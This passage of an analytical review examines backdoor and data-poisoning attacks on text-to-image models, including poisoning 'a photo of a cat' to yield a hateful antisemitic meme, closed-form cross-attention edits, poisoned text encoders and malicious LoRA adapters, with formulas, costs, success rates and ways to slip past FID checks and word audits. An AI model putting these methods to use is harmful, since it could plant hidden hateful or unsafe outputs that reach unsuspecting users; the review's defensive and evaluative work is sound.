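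The lack of tests with longer prompts is a more serious gap. If a user asked for a watercolour of a cat asleep on a sofa beside a child, the meme might replace the whole scene, replace only the cat, or not appear. A service owner would need to know which happens to estimate how many real requests a poisoned model would answer with the meme.

The same variant also worked on three versions of Stable Diffusion. With the Happy Merchant as the target, the scores were 82.37% for version 1.5, 80.93% for version 2.0 and 79.70% for version 2.1. Version 1.5 has a different text encoder from the other two, so the attack doesn't depend on one particular encoder. But all three combine a single text encoder with a U-Net, so the test covers only similar architectures.

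The evidence for nudity is a single demonstration, a random selection of images with no score reported. It is still informative because the model, Stable Diffusion v2, was trained on data from which Stability AI had filtered explicit pornography. Filtering limits what a model learns at first, but it can't stop someone from training the model on explicit images later.

### Newer models and closed services

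Wu and colleagues used only Stable Diffusion models. In their paper, last revised in February 2025, they wrote that these were the diffusion models academic researchers could fine-tune without restrictions. That reason no longer holds, because several newer image generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, have downloadable weights. Researchers could now repeat the experiment on them.

The newer designs differ in ways that could matter. The first FLUX models have no separate cross-attention layers, as *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) explains. They join the features of the text and the image and process both together. Their training objective, flow matching, is different too. In a common form, the noisy image is z_t = (1 − t)z + tε, and the network estimates the direction from picture to noise. The error for one example is

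‖(ε − z) − v_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

This loss is also a squared error, so the ideal answer for a caption is an average over the pictures that share it. If all of those pictures are memes, the ideal model draws memes. The loss therefore gives no reason to expect transformers to be immune. The loss alone doesn't determine whether five or twenty pairs would be enough, because that depends on how quickly a given network changes and how much else changes with it.

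The closest evidence from a transformer comes from Jang and colleagues, who hid small logos in training pictures and left the captions unchanged. After fine-tuning on these pictures, FLUX put the logo in 23.88% of images with one dataset and 33.88% with another. For SDXL, a U-Net, the figures were 45.00% and 39.68%. Jang and colleagues warn against comparing the models directly, because their architectures and image resolutions differ. The results show that FLUX can learn unwanted content from fine-tuning and reproduce it for ordinary prompts. But the logos were harmless, appeared in a minority of images and weren't tied to a particular subject. Blending a logo into a requested scene also differs from replacing a cat with a caricature.

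Stable Diffusion 3, another transformer, can be attacked by altering its three text encoders. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that the number an attacker must alter depends on the goal. Altering one encoder replaced a dog with another object in 100% of tests. Replacing the whole scene worked about 98% of the time when they altered all three encoders, compared with 70% when they altered only the two CLIP encoders. Their attack relied on a secret character in the prompt, and its targets were harmless things that the model could already draw. These results don't show whether a few meme pictures could overwrite an ordinary word in the same model.

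Some recent generators are autoregressive instead of diffusion-based. They build an image as a sequence of small coded pieces, called tokens, and predict each one from those before it. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two open models of this kind. In Liquid, a common word in the prompt led to brand promotion or ideological content in 55% of generations. In Janus-Pro, poisoned training data succeeded 63.1% of the time on average. These attacks could reach innocent users, as Wu and colleagues' attack does, but they inserted things like logos, political symbols and smoking.

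Together, these studies make it likely that Wu and colleagues' attack would work in some form on newer open models, but its efficiency there is much less certain. An attacker might need hundreds of pairs instead of twenty, or might damage the model so badly that nobody would use it.

Wu and colleagues say they couldn't test the attack on closed services, because companies offer models such as the DALL·E family only through an interface. They believe it would also work on closed diffusion models, because these too turn the prompt into an embedding that guides the image. That is a reasonable prediction if someone fine-tuned such a model on mismatched pairs, but it is little help in judging the risk to a closed service. The main obstacle there is getting access to the weights or the training data, and an outsider who can only send prompts can't carry out the basic attack.

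Closed models can draw hateful content. *AnimalFarm* (2026) tested current generators with requests for hateful images of animal characters with human traits. GPT Image 2, a closed model from OpenAI, returned an image for 66.6% of the text-only requests, and all of those images were hateful. Qwen-Image, an open model, returned hateful images for 99.3%. These figures don't measure vulnerability to poisoning, because the researchers asked for hateful content and did not change the models' weights. They do suggest that an attacker with access to a current model's weights would often need to teach it only when to draw such content, since it can already draw it.

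## Why the damage spreads to other prompts, and how far it can be hidden

Poisoning a model on one prompt can also change what it draws for others. Wu and colleagues call these unintended changes side effects. They trained a model on 20 image-caption pairs that tied the Happy Merchant, a hateful meme, to "a photo of a cat". Afterwards, "a photo of a dog" also produced images that resembled the caricature, as did the airplane and truck prompts to a lesser degree. When the researchers targeted dogs instead, the same happened to the cat prompt. The training loss doesn't depend on what the model draws for subjects missing from the poisoned data, so in principle those images could have stayed the same.

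The damage also reached prompts that nobody had picked for the comparison. The unmodified model's FID on MSCOCO captions was 40.404. It rose to 91.853 with 20 pairs tying the Happy Merchant meme to cats, and to 84.680 when the meme was tied to dogs. Some of those captions ask for a cat or a dog, but these are only two of MSCOCO's about 90 object categories, so most of the increase probably comes from captions about other things. An owner who ran this standard check on the original and the altered model would have good reason to reject the altered one.

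### Similarity as the model draws it

Wu and colleagues first supposed that dogs suffered because cats and dogs are both animals, but that doesn't account for airplanes and trucks. They therefore measured how alike two prompts are in the unmodified model's own pictures. The model generated 100 images for each prompt, BLIP converted every image into a list of features, and the researchers averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs:

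C(q, t) = (1/100²) Σ_j Σ_k sim(E(a_j), E(b_k))

Here a_j are the images for a prompt q, b_k are the images for the targeted prompt t, and E is BLIP's image encoder. The researchers call the result conceptual similarity. Of the subjects they tried, trucks were the least similar to cats, at the 60.49% noted earlier. In every case they tested, the less conceptually similar a prompt was to the targeted prompt, the less its images resembled the meme.

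This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Each case has only three non-targeted prompts, which would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The cases also reuse the same few prompts, so they aren't independent.

A simplified calculation shows why such a pattern is plausible. Take one weight matrix W that multiplies a prompt's embedding, such as a key or value matrix in cross-attention. A training step on a caption with embedding c changes the matrix by

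ΔW = −η g cᵀ

where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output. For another prompt, with embedding c′, the layer's output then changes by

ΔW c′ = −η g (c · c′)

The trained caption's output changes by −η g (c · c). The other prompt's output therefore changes by that amount multiplied by (c · c′)/(c · c), which is the cosine similarity if the two embeddings have equal length. This change is zero only if the embeddings are at right angles, which is unlikely for two short captions built on the same sentence. A real model has many layers and represents each caption as a series of vectors, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

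Other work supports looking at cross-attention. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, poisoned models through training data alone. When they taught a model to draw a banana for "hat", the attention for that word moved from the outline of a hat to that of a banana. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, kept the text encoder fixed and analysed cross-attention as the module that learns which words go with which visual features.

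### What one clean picture repairs

If damage spreads between similar prompts, a repair might spread too. Wu and colleagues added one ordinary, correctly captioned picture of a dog to the 20 Happy Merchant pairs. The FID fell from 91.853 to 49.375, which removed about 83% of the increase caused by the poisoning. With the other three memes, the same method gave scores between 40.432 and 42.611. Dog prompts produced dogs again, and prompts for airplanes and trucks also recovered, although the training set contained no pictures of either.

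The repair also lowered resemblance to the caricature, by 10.92 points for dogs and 5.39 points for the targeted cats. The loss for cats may be larger than Wu and colleagues suggest when they say that the attack "slightly degrades". In another of their poisoned models, where the repair failed, dog images scored 80.16%. If dogs started near that score here, the repair lowered them to about 69%, at which point they looked like ordinary dogs. So roughly 11 points may separate the caricature from a normal dog on this scale, and the cats' loss of 5.39 points would be about half that.

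However, the size of the loss probably varies from run to run. The two falls are averages over five runs, each with a different dog picture. In a separate test with the same settings, the cat prompt scored 80.93%, only 0.41 points below the basic attack's highest score with any number of pairs. The sample images still show the memes' main features in all four cases.

The failed repair used ten pictures of cartoon automobiles, which are much less similar to cats than dogs are. Cat images scored 81.19% against the caricature and dog images 80.16%, so ten unrelated pictures repaired the dog prompt less than one related picture had. Without a suitable repair, the side effect on dogs was almost as strong as the attack itself.

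The phrase "a photo of a" may contribute to the side effects, but it can't be the whole cause. All the captions in these experiments begin with it, so the training might have tied the meme to the phrase as well as to cats, which would explain the odd results for trucks and airplanes. But the automobile captions began with the same words and didn't fix the results for dogs. The damage also appeared on MSCOCO captions, which don't follow a fixed wording.

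When a caption already describes the meme, there is less to overwrite, as the results for "cartoon frog" showed. With such captions and only five pairs, the FID was between 40.322 and 44.227 without a clean picture, and between 40.192 and 41.912 with one. For the Happy Merchant, adding the clean picture lowered the targeted prompt's score by only 1.66 points.

The attacker can no longer freely choose the prompt. An attack that works only for a prompt like "cartoon frog" can't target a community the way one on "a photo of a kippah" could, unless its members happen to type "cartoon frog". The people who do type it have also asked for something close to the image they get.

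The repaired models may still have undetected damage. The Happy Merchant model's FID was still about 9 points above the original's after its images of dogs, airplanes and trucks had recovered, so some other captions were presumably still producing distorted images. Wu and colleagues accept that side effects may remain, because nobody can list every prompt in advance.

### Does similarity explain the spread in other models?

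Shan and colleagues ran a much larger test. They poisoned single concepts in SDXL, so that a prompt for a dog might return a cat, and checked about 2,000 other concepts. They measured the distance between concepts in the text encoder's embeddings instead of in the generated images. They counted an image as a success for the attack if a CLIP classifier labeled it as something other than the concept in the prompt.

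| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in this range | Success with 100 poisoned examples | Success with 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The damage falls with distance, as Wu and colleagues also found. The bottom row fits their result less well. Unpoisoned models had a classification error of up to 8% in the same test, so the 5% or 6% in that row means no measurable damage to the vast majority of concepts. In Wu and colleagues' model, the meme appeared even for prompts about trucks.

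The results probably differ because of the rest of the training data. Shan and colleagues mixed their poisoned examples with tens of thousands of ordinary picture-caption pairs, which helped the model keep drawing everything else correctly. In Wu and colleagues' basic attack, every training picture was a meme, and adding one clean picture was enough to make the model draw trucks again. The two studies also measured the damage differently. A truck with a few of the caricature's features would raise Wu and colleagues' score, but a classifier might still label it a truck. Prompts similar to the poisoned one seem to suffer first, and how far the damage spreads seems to depend on the amount of clean data.

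Distance between text embeddings also does not account for some of the spread. "A dragon" and "fantasy art" are far apart by that measure, yet poisoning "fantasy art" damaged images of dragons. It also damaged paintings in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, when the prompt gave only his name. Shan and colleagues repeated this test with 195 artists and the styles they are known for. With 200 poisoned examples of a style, the attack succeeded on 91% to 96% of images requested by artist name alone, depending on the model. Such prompts share little wording but produce similar pictures, which supports measuring similarity from images, as Wu and colleagues did.

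Longer prompts didn't offer much protection either. With 200 poisoned examples, SDXL drew the wrong thing for 89% to 91% of prompts that placed the poisoned concept in a new setting, viewpoint, colour or artistic style. The success rate was above 80% on prompts of more than 30 words. Wu and colleagues didn't test prompts with several concepts, but these figures make it more likely that their attack would work on them. The figures don't prove it, because a cat can replace a dog in most scenes more easily than a meme can.

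Similar spread occurs without an attacker. In *Assessing Open-world Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024) made ten models, each by teaching Stable Diffusion one harmless subject, such as a lamp or a lighthouse, from five pictures. They used DreamBooth with its safeguard of extra pictures from the same class. They gave each model and the original the same 10,000 user prompts with the same starting noise. Many of the images changed, although most of the prompts had nothing to do with the new subject, and some no longer matched the prompt. The changes were larger for closely related subjects but not limited to them.

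Laria and colleagues also used the models as image classifiers, choosing the caption that gave the smallest denoising error for each picture. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, average accuracy fell from 81.60% to 75.92%. On several other datasets, the worst-hit class lost around 60 points. When they added a training term that kept the new model's outputs close to the original's, accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered to 80.98%. So the presence or absence of side effects doesn't prove whether someone tampered with a model.

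Attempts to remove a concept have the same problem. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six removal methods on 5,056 prompts that combined objects with sizes, colours and materials. The unedited model correctly drew the objects that removal was meant to leave intact about 92% of the time. After removal, the figure was between 53% and 68%, with the largest drops for the objects closest to the removed one. For instance, a model with "blue couch" removed could no longer draw a blue chair.

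Their results also show that damage doesn't always spread to prompts with similar meanings. Models that no longer drew a bird for "a bird" still drew one when asked for a red bird. By analogy, a poisoned model might return the meme for one description of a cat and an ordinary cat for another, so a few normal cat images wouldn't show that the model is unpoisoned.

### Damage around the attacker's chosen content

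Chen and Zhu's study of text-encoder backdoors is often a less direct test than it first appears, because they mainly tested prompts similar to what the attacker wanted the model to produce, while Wu and colleagues and Shan and colleagues tested prompts similar to the one the attacker had poisoned. Chen and Zhu's black-and-white backdoor, described earlier, is an example. When they reproduced Shan and colleagues' attack by poisoning dogs to become cats, prompts about cats drifted more than unrelated prompts did. The equivalent prompts for the Happy Merchant would be requests for cartoon men or caricatures, which Wu and colleagues didn't check for side effects in their cat model.

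Chen and Zhu describe the drift near the attacker's chosen meaning x₀ with a first-order approximation:

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J δ

The drift, Δf, is the difference between the backdoored and the original embedding, δ is a small change in meaning, and J is a matrix that gives the drift's sensitivity to such changes. The drift at x₀ is small because training holds x₀ roughly in place. The added drift from a change in meaning, Jδ, can be large in a few directions, so prompts that differ from x₀ in those directions move a lot, while others hardly move.

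The effect on images was clear for styles but not for objects. Chen and Zhu compared how well images fit their prompts before and after the attack. The fit worsened significantly more for black-and-white prompts than for matched neutral ones (p < 0.001). For the backdoor that produced dogs, the difference between dog-related and unrelated prompts was not significant (p = 0.83). They argue that the fit still worsened badly for the worst-hit dog prompts, but the evidence is weak. At the 5% mark, the drop was 0.0261 for dog prompts and 0.0229 for unrelated ones, and at the 1% mark it was slightly larger for the unrelated prompts.

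How much the damage spreads also depends on what the attacker changes. A backdoor that altered only the embedding of one placeholder word, not the encoder's weights, caused almost no drift in prompts without that word. Chen and Zhu didn't alter the denoiser and say that attacks on it may behave differently, so their results can't confirm Wu and colleagues' account of an attack that works through fine-tuning on memes, though they fit the general idea that damage collects near related meanings.

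### Can FID on everyday captions establish stealth?

Many studies assume that the damage can be hidden. *REDEditing* (2025), which edits models to plant backdoors, measures stealth by FID on MSCOCO captions. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen and colleagues altered the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 and found slightly higher FID scores on 10,000 images, while scores for how well the images matched clean prompts stayed stable. They concluded that the attack does not affect the model's usefulness.

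The formula for FID shows why that conclusion is risky. Suppose an attack changes a share p of the test images and moves their features by d on average. If a was the gap between the average features of real and generated images before the attack, the first term of the FID becomes

‖a − p d‖² = ‖a‖² − 2p (a · d) + p²‖d‖²

If one image in 1,000 is changed, p² is one in a million, so the last term almost vanishes. The middle term shrinks more slowly, but its sign depends on whether the change moves the average towards the real photographs or away from them. A little damage can therefore lower the FID, which makes the model look better. The term that compares covariances also responds weakly to rare changes.

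Wu and colleagues' own results include such cases. With five pairs and a caption that already suited the meme, the Porky and Sheeeit models scored 40.328 and 40.322, slightly below the unmodified model's 40.404. But they report that this version of the attack had side effects on related cartoon prompts. In the Pepe model, which scored 43.393, the frog's red lips appeared in images of other subjects.

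Differences of a tenth of a point may also be noise, because the usual FID network gives 2,048 features per image and 2,000 images are too few to estimate how that many features vary together. Scores also can't be compared between studies. Shan and colleagues, who used 20,000 captions, scored a model that outputs random noise at 49.4. Wu and colleagues' repaired Happy Merchant model scored 49.375, even though it drew recognisable dogs and trucks.

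FID is much better at detecting widespread damage. Shan and colleagues' clean SDXL scored 15.0, and the score rose to 28.5 with 100 poisoned concepts and 47.4 with 500. Since 100 poisoned concepts added only 13.5 points in total, a single one, mixed with enough clean data, might add a tenth of a point or less. Ding and colleagues explain the collapse by treating training as matching a map of word meanings to a map of visual features. They prove that, by their measure, the matching gets harder as more concepts are poisoned. Eventually the model links ordinary prompts to meaningless images.

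A large rise in FID, as with the score of 91.853, is therefore good evidence that an attack has failed to stay hidden, but an unchanged FID shows only that the attack would pass an FID test. Match scores averaged over general captions have the same weakness. Earlier work had reported that the black-and-white backdoor lowered the match score from about 0.30 to 0.28, but Chen and Zhu found drops of up to 0.10 among the black-and-white prompts themselves.

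Comparing the altered model's images with the original's, one by one, is more sensitive. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, gives both models the same harmless prompt and the same starting noise, and measures how much the two pictures differ. Laria and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning changes pictures too, so that difference should be compared with the change harmless fine-tuning causes. Chen and Zhu included a harmlessly fine-tuned encoder for this comparison.

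Even a paired comparison can find damage only in the prompts it includes, and a few thousand captions of everyday photographs may not mention a kippah at all.

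## Access to the weights: whole models, text encoders and adapters

How far the damage spreads depends partly on which weights the attacker changes. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so getting altered weights into someone else's system is usually harder than finding a copy to alter. Some attacks work only if the victim accepts a complete model from the attacker. Others need only a replacement text encoder, or an adapter that the victim loads onto a base model from a trustworthy source.

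### Control of the whole fine-tuning run

Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the most access, although their attack changes only the picture-caption pairs. An ordinary request for a picture of a cat triggers it.

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, changed the loss as well. Their method, BadT2I, retrains the whole denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and keeps a frozen copy of the original for comparison:

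loss = λ L_backdoor + (1 − λ) ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_orig(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε_orig is the frozen copy's estimate. L_backdoor trains the model to learn the backdoor. The other term serves the stealth goal by penalising any change in how the model responds to ordinary captions. Wu and colleagues' basic attack does not include this penalty.

To make a model draw cats when asked for dogs, Zhai and colleagues took captioned pictures of cats, replaced "cat" with "dog" in the captions, and added an invisible character as the trigger. They trained the altered denoiser to respond to the false caption as a frozen copy of the original responds to the true one. Training took 500 pictures, half of them of dogs. The model also drew a kitten when a prompt with the trigger asked for a puppy, although "puppy" had not appeared in the training captions.

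At best, the backdoor replaced an object 73% of the time and imposed a style 75.7% of the time. Adding a fixed patch to the corner of the image was easier and worked 98.8% of the time. Training the model to add the patch took less than two hours on four data-centre graphics cards, and the other goals took four times as many training steps.

Zhai and colleagues also tried a short phrase of common words as the trigger. At first, prompts that contained only part of the phrase produced the patch too. They fixed this by adding captions to the stealth term that contained part of the phrase or had the full phrase in the wrong place. The backdoor then activated only when a prompt began with the complete phrase.

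The patch backdoor remained after 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers quickly removed it by fine-tuning the model on normal pictures whose captions began with the trigger, but an owner would have to find the trigger first.

### Retraining a small part of the denoiser

An attacker can poison a model by retraining only part of the denoiser. The method in *BadBlocks* trains selected layers in the second half of the U-Net, where the network rebuilds the picture at increasing resolution. This changes 18 million of the model's 1,066 million weights, or about 1.7%. One pass over 20,000 training samples took 1.4 hours and 5.6 GB of graphics memory, which a consumer graphics card can handle. BadT2I took 7.5 hours and 18.5 GB.

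The attack worked more than 99.8% of the time on each of three models. The researchers judged success by how closely the output matched a fixed target picture, so this rate isn't directly comparable with Zhai and colleagues' rate for changing dogs into cats.

Changing fewer weights also did less damage to ordinary images. The FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose by about 4%, compared with 73.4% when the researchers retrained the whole U-Net with the same share of poisoned examples. Training more blocks of the network did not reliably strengthen the attack. *STEDiff* also reports considerable redundancy in backdoor training.

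Most of the triggers in *BadBlocks* were odd characters or phrases that few people would type. But one was a single English word, and it worked 98.5% of the time, so an everyday word could presumably be a trigger too. *BadBlocks* didn't measure how such a trigger would affect related subjects, where Wu and colleagues found the most damage.

### Editing the cross-attention matrices

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, removed the training altogether. Their attack calculates new values for the key and value matrices in the denoiser's cross-attention layers. For each matrix W, it looks for a replacement W* that treats the trigger as W treats the target, while staying close to W:

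minimise ‖W* c_trigger − W c_target‖² + λ‖W* − W‖²

This expression is quadratic in W*, so it has a single lowest point, and ordinary algebra finds it. If the trigger is one vector, the solution simplifies to

W* = W + W(c_target − c_trigger) c_triggerᵀ / (λ + ‖c_trigger‖²)

The edit moves the trigger's output most of the way to the target's output when λ is small compared with ‖c_trigger‖². For another prompt with embedding c′, the output changes by

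W(c_target − c_trigger) × (c_trigger · c′) / (λ + ‖c_trigger‖²)

The change is large when c′ resembles the trigger, as it was in the calculation for fine-tuning, so direct editing alone doesn't avoid side effects. When Wang and colleagues tied "beautiful cat" to a gun, "cat" alone could set off the backdoor, and so could "beautiful" in a request for a flower. They solved this by making a list of protected words and adding a term ‖W* c_word − W c_word‖² for each one, which penalizes changes to that word's output. The optimization problem still has an exact solution with these terms added.

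The edit takes about one second on a single graphics card, needs no training pictures and changes 2.2% of the U-Net's weights. When the edit tied the phrase "beautiful cat" to a zebra, all 1,000 test images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed a zebra. The FID, an image-quality score where lower is better, rose only from 16.16 to 16.29. A model with five backdoors still produced the intended targets 99.5% of the time.

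The trigger can also be a single everyday word, so there are no separate words to protect. Wang and colleagues made the word "cat" produce images of guns. An attacker could therefore get close to Wu and colleagues' result without a training set, as long as the model can already draw the harmful image from a description.

If no description works, Wang and colleagues instead search for an embedding that makes the unmodified model reproduce a given picture, then use that embedding as the target. The search takes about five minutes. Their test picture was a photograph of a zebra. A hateful meme might be harder to reproduce, because the search can only use features the model has already learned.

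*REDEditing* starts from the same equation. The scene-based backdoor by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, changes the same matrices through training.

### Replacing only the text encoder

An attacker can leave the denoiser untouched and alter the component that interprets the prompt. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, the altered encoder Ẽ learns from the original encoder E:

loss = average d(E(w), Ẽ(w)) + β × average d(E(y), Ẽ(v + trigger))

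Here d measures the distance between two embeddings, w is an ordinary prompt, v is a prompt to which the attacker adds the trigger, and y is the prompt that describes the attacker's image. Training requires text but no images, and adding one backdoor takes less than two minutes. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the victim's system. The same encoder can be used in several image generators and in image search.

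The researchers used emojis and whole words as triggers, as well as lookalike characters. An encoder that gives a new meaning to an existing word could affect anyone who types that word. The researchers chose inoffensive targets for their experiments. Because the attack doesn't change the denoiser, it can only produce images of things the denoiser could already generate.

Newer models often have several text encoders, so altering one may not be enough to control the model. Stable Diffusion 3 has three: the smaller CLIP-L, the larger CLIP-G and a language model named T5-XXL. How many encoders an attacker must alter depends on the goal. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen and colleagues also repeated the successful attacks using adapters on the encoders instead of retraining all the encoders' weights.

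| Goal | Encoders the attacker must alter | Weights trained | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | CLIP-G | 6.3 million | 99% |
| Change the style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 8.1 million | 100% |
| Change an action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 8.1 million | 77% |
| Replace the whole scene | All three | 11.4 million | 99% |

Even the largest of these attacks trains only 0.2% of the 5.6 billion weights in the three encoders, so using several encoders complicates the attack but barely increases the training required. Having several encoders helps most against an attacker who can replace only one component and wants to override the entire prompt. Changing an action was difficult even with all three encoders altered, perhaps because the denoiser controls much of the arrangement of people and objects.

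Because the trigger was a secret character, an ordinary prompt wouldn't set off these backdoors.

### One adapter with a hidden phrase

Attacks through adapters require the least trust from the victim, who can use an untouched base model from a reliable source and still load the backdoor with an adapter. Users routinely download these small files to add a character, an object or a painting style. A malicious adapter has to perform its advertised function well to attract users, which makes the attack harder to train.

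*When LoRA Betrays* tests an adapter that draws sports cars. The adapter is meant to draw a car for "a photo of a car", but a target object (a cat, a dog or a plane) for "a photo of a cool car". The researchers first trained a standard adapter on a mix of ordinary car pictures and mislabelled pictures of the target. It produced the target in 5.4% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL.

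Wu and colleagues' equally simple method worked because their basic attack did not preserve the model's normal pictures of cats. Here the same adapter must still produce normal pictures of cars, and a training step on one phrase also affects phrases with similar embeddings. If a step that moves "cool car" towards a cat moves "car" 90% as far, training on the next ordinary picture of a car reverses most of the progress. The researchers call this a semantic conflict.

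They also blame the adapter's low rank, which limits the changes its two thin matrices can represent. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' edit for a single trigger vector works with a rank of one. The standard training loss seems to be the larger problem, because it doesn't train the model to separate the two phrases before giving them different pictures.

The method in *When LoRA Betrays*, MasqLoRA, adds that instruction. It trains the text encoder's part of the adapter with a second loss:

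L_con = (1 − s_target)² + (1 + s_normal)²

Here s_target is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the trigger word and the target, and s_normal is the cosine similarity between those of the trigger word and the normal subject. The loss falls as "cool" moves towards "cat" and away from "car". The denoiser then receives an input that already resembles a prompt for a cat, so it doesn't have to learn to produce two very different pictures from nearly the same input. MasqLoRA also gives the mislabelled pictures extra weight at high noise levels, where the denoiser sets the overall structure of the image.

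With these changes, the success rate rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, with an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging the images. The comparison with the simple method isn't entirely fair, because MasqLoRA's adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 28 million weights and the simple one had 15 million. But success was also low when the researchers turned off the second loss in MasqLoRA, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. When they made that loss too strong, "car" began to produce cats as well, a side effect like those Wu and colleagues found.

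The adapter otherwise worked as advertised. For ordinary car prompts, its images scored 31.42 for how well they matched the text, compared with 32.36 for an adapter without a backdoor.

#### Unsafe images from an everyday phrase

The researchers then hid backdoors in adapters for six art styles, including pixel art and oil painting. The trigger was a common phrase used to ask for good image quality. When a prompt contained this phrase and the name of the style, the adapters produced images of nudity, violence, horror, gore, deformity or self-harm. The success rate was between 75.1% and 88.1% across all 36 combinations of style and content.

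This attack comes closest to Wu and colleagues' threat among those that hide a trigger phrase in an adapter. An innocent user could easily set it off, and the results are unsafe by any ordinary standard. But it probably wouldn't stay hidden. If a fifth of an adapter's users include the phrase and the backdoor works 80% of the time, 16% of its images will be unsafe, and people will soon complain. The study didn't include hateful memes, which fewer users might recognise and report.

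Users often load several adapters together, so the researchers also combined their malicious ones. With four loaded, the object backdoors still worked 91.6% of the time, but the success rate of the style backdoors fell from 81.4% to 65.5%. Combining the four style adapters also made ordinary images match their prompts much less closely, with a score of 23.4 instead of 30.6. A user might blame this on incompatible adapters rather than a backdoor.

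#### Looking for a word that has changed its meaning

The alignment that makes the attack work also leaves evidence. In the base model, "car" and "cool car" have similar embeddings. In the malicious adapter, they don't. *When LoRA Betrays* therefore proposes an audit called systematic semantic probing. An auditor lists common words that people might combine with the adapter's subject. For each word, the auditor calculates

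drop = sim_base("car", "cool car") − sim_adapter("car", "cool car")

where sim is the similarity of the two phrases, once in the base model and once with the adapter loaded. A harmless adapter should change most similarities slightly. A very large drop for one word suggests that the adapter has given it a new meaning.

This takes much less work than generating and inspecting images for every possible prompt. In the researchers' demonstration, the similarity dropped sharply at "cool" in both the text encoder and the U-Net, while a harmless adapter stayed close to the base model. But they tested this on their own attack and reported no rates for false alarms or missed backdoors. The audit also depends on the list of words. Any sensible list would include a phrase about image quality, but probably not a rare name or a secret character. An attacker who knew about the audit could also try to spread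 the change over several words, so that none shows a sharp drop.

### Two adapters that form a backdoor together

*LoRango* (2026) splits a backdoor between two adapters, called the Signature and the Payload. Each has a useful function, such as adding a style or a material. When a user loads both, the model produces something that neither the user nor the adapters' descriptions mentioned. The trigger is the combination of files, so it works with any prompt, and testing prompts for trigger words can't reveal it.

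The Signature adds a faint pattern to the denoiser's internal activity. The Payload contains a reader that responds to this pattern, and two branches that cancel each other when the pattern is absent. In one layer, the Payload's hidden effect is approximately

effect ≈ u × [φ(b + δ) − φ(b)]

Here b is the usual level of a signal in the layer, δ is the shift that the pattern causes, φ is a curved function already present in the denoiser, and u is the change the attacker wants. Without the Signature, δ is zero and the two terms cancel. A Signature from a different pair adds a different pattern, which barely affects this reader, so δ stays close to zero.

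The curve is essential. If every layer were linear in these signals, the effect of loading both adapters would be the sum of their separate effects, and two harmless adapters would make a harmless pair. To measure the part that exists only in combination, the researchers calculate

interaction = output(both) − output(Signature) − output(Payload) + output(neither)

This is zero for a purely additive system but not for a real denoiser, so testing two adapters separately can't show that they are safe together.

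The matched pairs produced the attacker's target in 97.9% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL. The altered adapters produced it in 2.8% to 4.6% of images when used alone. In a test with four pairs, only 0.5% of the 1,200 images from mismatched adapters showed the target. The attack also worked in realistic conditions, with a success rate of 87% to 99% when four unrelated adapters were loaded as well, and at least 95% on RealVisXL, a different version of SDXL, without retraining.

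The cancelling branches do much to hide the attack. When the researchers removed the part that suppresses leftover effects in the output, the pair still succeeded 97% of the time, but the average pixel difference between an altered adapter's images and those of its harmless original rose from 0.005 to 0.071.

Even with the cancellation, the separate adapters look less harmless than the paper suggests. The classifier found the target in 0% of images from harmless adapters, so the 2.8% rate for a single altered adapter is probably more than classifier noise. Someone who generated 100 images with one altered adapter would have about a 94% chance of seeing the target at least once (1 − 0.972^100 ≈ 0.94). They might not recognise it as a warning, because an unexpected material or style can look like an ordinary mistake.

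Most of the experiments in *LoRango* tested hidden changes of object, style or material, or disrupted the scene. The paper also tests the same six kinds of unsafe image as *When LoRA Betrays*. The success rate was at least 80% in 17 of 24 combinations, with 1,000 images for each. But *LoRango* barely explains how the researchers made the pairs produce this content, and it gives no unsafe-image rates for the adapters alone. The evidence for hidden unsafe images is therefore weaker than the evidence for hidden changes of object or style.

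The attack needs no particular prompt, but users must load both files. If 1% of users choose the Signature and 1% independently choose the Payload, only one user in 10,000 has both, so an attacker would probably advertise them as a set. The main difficulty in auditing a collection is the number of combinations, since 1,000 adapters form 499,500 possible pairs.

The two adapter attacks also perform differently on newer models. In *LoRango*'s tests, MasqLoRA worked 90% of the time on SDXL, but only 20% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 25% on FLUX. The paired adapters worked 95% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3 and 80% on FLUX. Each figure comes from 20 images, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. MasqLoRA depends on changing what a word means in the text encoder, which may be harder in a model with several encoders.

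### Comparing cost, triggers and evidence

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, criticise existing attacks for relying on unnatural prompts that people can't easily read. This criticism applies to the attacks that use invisible or lookalike characters, but not to Wu and colleagues' ordinary cat prompt, "beautiful cat" in *EvilEdit*, or the quality phrase in *When LoRA Betrays*. *LoRango* needs no special wording.

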